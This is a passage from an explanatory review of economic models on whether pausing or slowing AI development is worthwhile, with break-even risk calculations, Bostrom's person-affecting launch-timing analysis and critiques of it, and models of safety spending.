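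*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both ways of learning. People can learn by doing as they scale a technology up, which risks committing them to something dangerous, or by waiting for time to reveal problems, which delays the benefits. They may need to do both to discover some harms, such as a side effect of widespread use that takes years to show.

In their model, a company decides at each date how far to scale the technology and cannot scale it back. The company may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from harm than society does. The regulator sets a cap on scale for each date and adjusts later caps as evidence arrives. For example, the regulator might let companies double the computing power they use for training this year, and allow another doubling next year only if tests of the new models find nothing alarming.

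Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule, including a tax, gives the regulator a better worst-case result than the cap. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A company with better information stays below the cap only when it has reason to be cautious, and its caution also benefits society. A fixed ban would not adapt to good or bad news. Under their assumptions, the cap is also the only rule that a regulator would never have reason to replace later, among those that do equally well in the worst case.

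Their proof does not determine how strict the cap should be. If the regulator expected to learn little by waiting, the best cap might not slow companies at all. The regulator must also be able to measure how far companies have scaled and enforce the cap on all of them, or rivals beyond its reach could catch up.

### Science and engineered pandemics

Clancy, who estimated the value of slightly faster progress, has also modelled the dangers science can create. He weighs gains in income and health against forecast damage from new biological capabilities, which could lead to engineered pandemics that are more frequent and deadly than past pandemics. The forecasts come from a large tournament among specialists and *superforecasters*, people with strong records of accurate prediction.

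If Clancy leaves out the small chance that these capabilities end advanced civilisation, the expected returns to science are strongly positive, so slowing science would do more harm than good. If he includes that chance, the answer depends on how much he values the long-run future and on whose forecasts he uses, because forecasters disagree widely about how likely such a collapse is. Someone who expects almost no chance of collapse should want faster science, but that may not hold for someone who expects a larger chance and cares about distant generations.

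Even if the more pessimistic forecasts are right, a pause might not reduce the risk. Suppose engineered pandemics would be a serious danger from 2035 until good defences arrived in 2060. If a pause delayed both the danger and the defences by a year, the danger would last from 2036 to 2061, which is still 25 years. The pause would shorten it to 24 years only if the defences still arrived in 2060. Slowing only the dangerous research would do this, but slowing all of biology might not.

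### What would have to improve during the wait

The models differ mostly in where safety comes from. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, it comes from better technology and greater wealth, which a general slowdown postpones along with the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, it comes from evidence that arrives with time. AI could become safer in both ways, and the table shows how a pause on training new AI models would probably affect each.

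| Source of safety | During the pause | Effect on the risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, institutions and public understanding | Continue to develop, if governments use the time | Falls |
| Safety research on existing models | Continues, perhaps with more staff and chips | Falls until researchers run out of useful work |
| Safety research that needs stronger models | Waits | None |
| Safety spending by a richer society | Grows a little more slowly | Rises slightly |

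The balance therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models. If Amodei is right that current models are worth studying, researchers would now learn something from a pause. In Gan's scenario, too, nearly all the reduction in risk comes from safety research rather than the pause itself.

If advanced AI would end other dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, a one-year pause adds about 0.1 percentage points of state risk. With a step risk of 9 percent, total risk would still fall if people used that year to cut the step risk by more than about a ninetieth. If advanced AI would do nothing about those other dangers, the pause adds no state risk from them, and any cut in step risk would lower total risk.

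## How much catastrophe risk must one year of delay remove?

The *break-even risk reduction* is how much a delay must lower the probability of catastrophe for its benefits to equal its losses. For a one-year delay, it ranges from less than a millionth of a percentage point to more than two percentage points under plausible assumptions. The largest differences come from disagreement about whose welfare counts.

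### The break-even condition

Suppose people can launch advanced AI now or a year from now. Let *W* be the total value of a successful transition, added up over all later years, and let a catastrophe have a value of zero. If the launch has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, launching now has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*W*. Waiting a year changes this expected value in three ways.

1. People first live through a year at the present level of welfare, *u*₀.
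2. The launch loses value by coming later. Its value falls by the discount rate, ρ, and by the yearly background risk, *m*, that something else causes a catastrophe first. The loss is about (ρ + *m*)(1 − *p*)*W*.
3. If safety work lowers *p* by Δ*p* during the year, the expected value rises by Δ*p* × *W*.

The year breaks even when *u*₀ + Δ*p* × *W* equals (ρ + *m*)(1 − *p*)*W*. Dividing by *W* gives

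Δ*p* = (ρ + *m*)(1 − *p*) − *u*₀/*W*

The factor (1 − *p*) appears because delay loses less when the launch is more likely to fail. The last term, *u*₀/*W*, is the value of a year of present life as a share of the value of the whole transition, and it is close to zero if the future is very long. If the future lasts a fixed *T* years and is not discounted, 1/*T* replaces ρ, because a year of waiting uses up one of the *T* years.

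### A hundred-year example

Suppose the future lasts 100 years, there is no discounting or background risk, and a successful launch immediately raises everyone's consumption 100-fold. On Jones's scale, a year of life today is worth 6. If γ, the curvature of utility, is 2, a year after the transition is worth 6.99, so *W*, the value of all 100 years, is 699. When *p*, the risk of catastrophe, is close to zero, a year of delay breaks even if it lowers that risk by 0.01 − 6/699, or 0.14 percentage points. When *p* is 10 percent, the required reduction is 0.009 − 6/699, or 0.04 points.

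| γ | Break-even fall in risk, *p* near zero | *p* = 5% | *p* = 10% | Value of *p* above which waiting pays with no safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 points | 0.38 points | 0.33 points | 43% |
| 2 | 0.14 points | 0.09 points | 0.04 points | 14% |
| 3 | 0.08 points | 0.03 points | none needed | 8% |

The last column exists because a risky enough launch is worse than no launch. With γ at 2, a year after the transition is worth only about a sixth more than a year now. A launch with more than a 14 percent chance of killing everyone therefore lowers expected welfare, and delaying it helps even if nobody makes it safer. If its risk never fell, it would be best never to launch.

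These illustrative figures assume that welfare without AI would stay at today's level for the whole century, which overstates the benefit of AI. Ordinary growth would provide about half of the gain anyway, which is why Jones's own cutoff for infinite consumption at γ = 2 was 7.1 percent.

### Longer futures, discounting and other dangers

The next table changes one assumption at a time, keeping γ at 2.

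| Assumption | Break-even fall in risk, *p* near zero | *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year future | 0.14 points | 0.04 points |
| 1,000-year future | 0.014 points | 0.004 points |
| Million-year future | 0.000014 points | 0.000004 points |
| Endless future, 2% discount rate | 0.28 points | 0.08 points |
| Endless future, 5% discount rate | 0.71 points | 0.21 points |
| 100-year future, 0.1% yearly background risk that AI would end | 0.24 points | 0.13 points |
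| Million-year future, same background risk | 0.1 points | 0.09 points |

The longer the future, the less catastrophe risk a year of delay must remove to break even, because the lost year is a smaller share of what a catastrophe would destroy. Discounting raises this break-even figure, and a 2 percent rate gives the same answer as a future of only 50 years. The figure also depends on how quickly the benefits arrive. At a 2 percent discount rate, it would be 0.22 percentage points instead of 0.28 if consumption took 33 years to rise 100-fold, as on the hyperbolic path.

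Bostrom's 2003 essay on astronomical waste gives the most extreme trade-off between delay and risk. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and one percent of a billion is ten million. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to remove only about a ten-millionth of a percentage point of risk.

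That exchange rate accounts only for lost time. Waiting also prolongs exposure to other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. If these carried a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and advanced AI would end that risk, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk from AI would justify about ten years of waiting, rather than ten million. Ten years is still far longer than most proposed pauses.

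A 2021 model by Damon Binder, as Bostrom summarises it, weighs accumulating background risk against the one-time risk of launching superintelligence. It finds that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. This corresponds to dropping the discount rate and the value of the waiting year from the formula above, which leaves Δ*p* = *m*(1 − *p*). If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 1 percent with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, or about 9 percent with a background risk of 1 percent a year.

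### Counting only people alive today

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could lower their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

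His comparison is with a patient who has severe heart disease and must decide when to have a dangerous operation. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die first. On this view, ordinary deaths do the work of background risk in the formula, because everyone who dies during the delay misses the long life that AI would bring. An average of 40 remaining years means a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent. If the launch risk is 20 percent, a year's delay must remove

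0.025 × 0.8 − 1/1,400 = 1.9 percentage points

This is over 20 times the 0.08 points that a background risk of 0.1 percent would require in an almost endless future. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, someone who counts only existing people should wait eight months. Under Binder's condition, which counts humanity's whole future, the same work would justify waiting nearly 30 years.

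The two answers make the same assumptions about AI but differ in whose benefits they count. When a person dies of old age, their share of the benefits is permanently lost if only existing people count. Little is lost if all future people count, because humanity continues and new people are born. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed.

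The next table gives some of the delays that Bostrom calculates are best for existing people, assuming no discounting and no improvement in quality of life.

| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
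| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Most of the delays are under ten years. Waiting is pointless if safety work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if the work achieves a lot very quickly. Long delays are best only if the danger is great and safety work is fairly slow.

The model's constant yearly death rate of 2.5 percent overstates the loss from waiting. Bostrom says 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of the world's population. The model has too many deaths in the early years because it gives children and 80-year-olds the same chance of dying. With the actual death rate, a year's delay at a launch risk of 20 percent would have to remove only about 0.5 percentage points of risk. With 10 percent yearly safety progress, the best delay would then be roughly nine years instead of eight months, allowing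 for the death rate to rise as the people now alive age.

### How the answer changes with people's preferences

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the best delay. In the basic version of Bostrom's model, at a 20 percent launch risk, a 3 percent discount rate lowers the break-even risk reduction for a year of delay from 1.9 to 1.3 percentage points, because most of the extra years of life are centuries away. If life after the transition were also twice as good, the same rate would raise that figure from 2.0 to 2.9 points, because people who discount the future would be impatient for the improvement.

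People may also value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom includes this reluctance, along with a 3 percent discount rate and a doubling in the quality of life. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is 1.1 years. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is 8.4 years, and existing people could be better off on average with a launch then, even though it would still have about a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

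The best launch date also differs between people. At a launch risk of 20 percent, a year's delay must remove at least 7.9 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile for someone with ten years left to live, but only 1.3 points for someone with 60 years left. People who are poor or ill have less to lose and more to gain from a launch, so Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date.

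Better medicine would reduce the number of people who die during a delay. Bostrom thinks a 50-year delay might be worthwhile if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 percent within five years without superintelligence, because no more people would die than in a delay of under ten years now. Some readers suggested preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope of reviving them later. He replied that current methods might already work but hardly anyone uses them.

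### When to take the year

A year of safety work may achieve more at some times than at others, which the formula ignores. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after developers build AI capable of a full launch, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help. In one of his scenarios, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. The best pause is then about four months if the starting risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent.

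Suppose such a system would take five more years to build, and safety work before then removes only 5 percent of the risk each year. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best plan would be to build the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. The launch would still come 3.7 years earlier than if building took the full five years and no pause followed. This conclusion depends on people pausing once the system is built, when competitive pressure may be strongest.

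Tests could also help people decide when to stop waiting. In Bostrom's model with tests, people do not know the starting risk, and each test gives some evidence about it. They launch early if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk, but expected welfare rises in both scenarios.

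### Should only existing people count?

Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. If critics call the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström still holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations to a later paper that he may never write. Häggström also wants a majority of humanity to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

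Häggström also doubts that the model describes what existing people want. Many of them care about future generations, a concern the calculation leaves out. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and would not agree even to 1 percent.

Bostrom has answered similar complaints from readers of the forum LessWrong. He says he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth studying separately because it may be part of a more plausible view. He adds that a patient can use an analysis of an operation's risks and still make the decision. He also argues that governments spend much more on benefits for their present citizens than on protecting distant generations, so his earlier work, which counted all possible future people, was even further from how governments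 behave.

The defence is reasonable for the calculations but weaker for the surgery comparison, which the paper's abstract presents without any condition. Every patient will eventually die without treatment, but humanity has no such illness. A failed operation would also prevent future generations from being born.

In a comment on the post, one reader found that even a small concern for those later people changes the recommendation. The reader supposed that everyone would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the recommended delay then grows from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch falls from about 19 to 6 percent, and people still expect to live for about 1,000 years. In the cases Bostrom had tabulated without discounting, the delays all grew to at least four years.

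It is unclear how much people care about humanity's survival. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. A third replied that practically any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all those now alive lived happily. Both commenters could be right, because someone can care about humanity's survival without valuing it billions of times more than a human life.

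Another commenter objected that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as a small group using AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The break-even formula gives every catastrophe a value of zero, so if some would be worse than death, a year of delay would need to remove less risk to be worthwhile.

### Pausing compared with spending

Houlden added pauses to Jones's model of an AI that raises growth while it runs but brings a yearly risk of extinction. In his example, growth is 30 percent a year with AI and 2 percent without, and the yearly risk is 1 percent. A six-month pause cuts that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. He found that the pause raised welfare only when γ was fairly low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. The effects ranged from a loss of about 0.4 percent of all future welfare to a gain of 3.27 percent.

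For higher values of γ, this result is hard to reproduce. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, society should run the AI for only two or three years, which raises total welfare by about 1 percent. Postponing that gain for six months lowers welfare by about 0.01 percent, whereas cutting the yearly risk by a tenth raises it by about 0.25 percent, so the pause should be worthwhile. Houlden has corrected an error in his code for a related calculation, the best length of a pause, and he warns readers not to take his numbers literally.

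He also assumes that a pause makes AI safer by itself, though he notes that it would need to come with investment in safety research. Jones (2025) examines how much such investment would be worth if AI development went ahead. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3 percent of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large.

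In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: how strongly spending lowers the risk, the size of the risk, and the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01, 1 percent and 180, the ratio is 1.8 percent. His main case assumes that unlimited spending could halve a 1 percent risk, and that spending a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

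The result is sensitive to these guesses. Across 10 million combinations of assumptions, the best amount to spend averages 8.1 percent of output. It is at least 1 percent in about two thirds of cases. In a third it is zero, usually because the risk is tiny or spending hardly reduces it. These figures count only people alive now. Giving some weight to a future generation as large as the present one raises the average to 18.4 percent.

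In Jones's main case, ten years of spending to reduce risk uses about 1.6 years' output and removes 0.33 points of risk, or nearly five years' output for each point. With γ at 2, postponing a 100-fold rise in consumption for a year is about as bad for people as losing one year's present consumption. By this rough measure, a one-year delay would sacrifice less for each point of risk removed than Jones's spending if it removed more than about 0.2 points. The first dollars of spending remove more risk than the average dollar, so some spending would probably be worthwhile before any delay.

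### If the delay is more than a time shift

The break-even figures so far assume a pure time shift. If the economy partly catches up, the delay costs less. If the delay does lasting damage, the cost can be much greater, because the damage affects every later year.

If the delayed economy reaches 100 times present consumption only four months late, because ordinary growth continued during the year, the break-even figure is about a third as large. If consumption instead stays 8 percent below its old path forever, the delay also removes a fixed share of *W*, which is 0.75 percent when γ is 1 but only 0.012 percent when γ is 2.

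The delay might also prevent the transition from ever happening. A 1 percent chance of this reduces the expected gain from launching by 1 percent, as much as a one-year delay would if the future lasts 100 years, or a 10,000-year delay if it lasts a million years. The table adds each kind of loss to the formula, assuming that *p* is near zero and that there is no discounting or background risk.

| Effect of a one-year delay | 100-year future, γ = 1 | 100-year future, γ = 2 | Million-year future, γ = 1 | Million-year future, γ = 2 |
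|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition four months late | 0.15 points | 0.05 points | 0.000015 points | 0.000005 points |
| Transition one year late | 0.43 points | 0.14 points | 0.00004 points | 0.000014 points |
| One year late, and consumption 8% lower for ever | 1.2 points | 0.15 points | 0.75 points | 0.012 points |
| One year late, with a 1% chance that it never happens | 0.87 points | 0.28 points | 0.43 points | 0.14 points |

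For someone who cares about the distant future, whether a pause ends matters more than how long it lasts. A delay that only postpones growth needs to remove almost no catastrophe risk to be worthwhile, but one with a small chance of becoming permanent must remove thousands of times more. In a million-year future with γ at 2, a one-year pause with a 1 percent chance of never ending must remove 0.14 percentage points of risk, about as much as a one-year delay that is certain to end must remove in a future of only a century.
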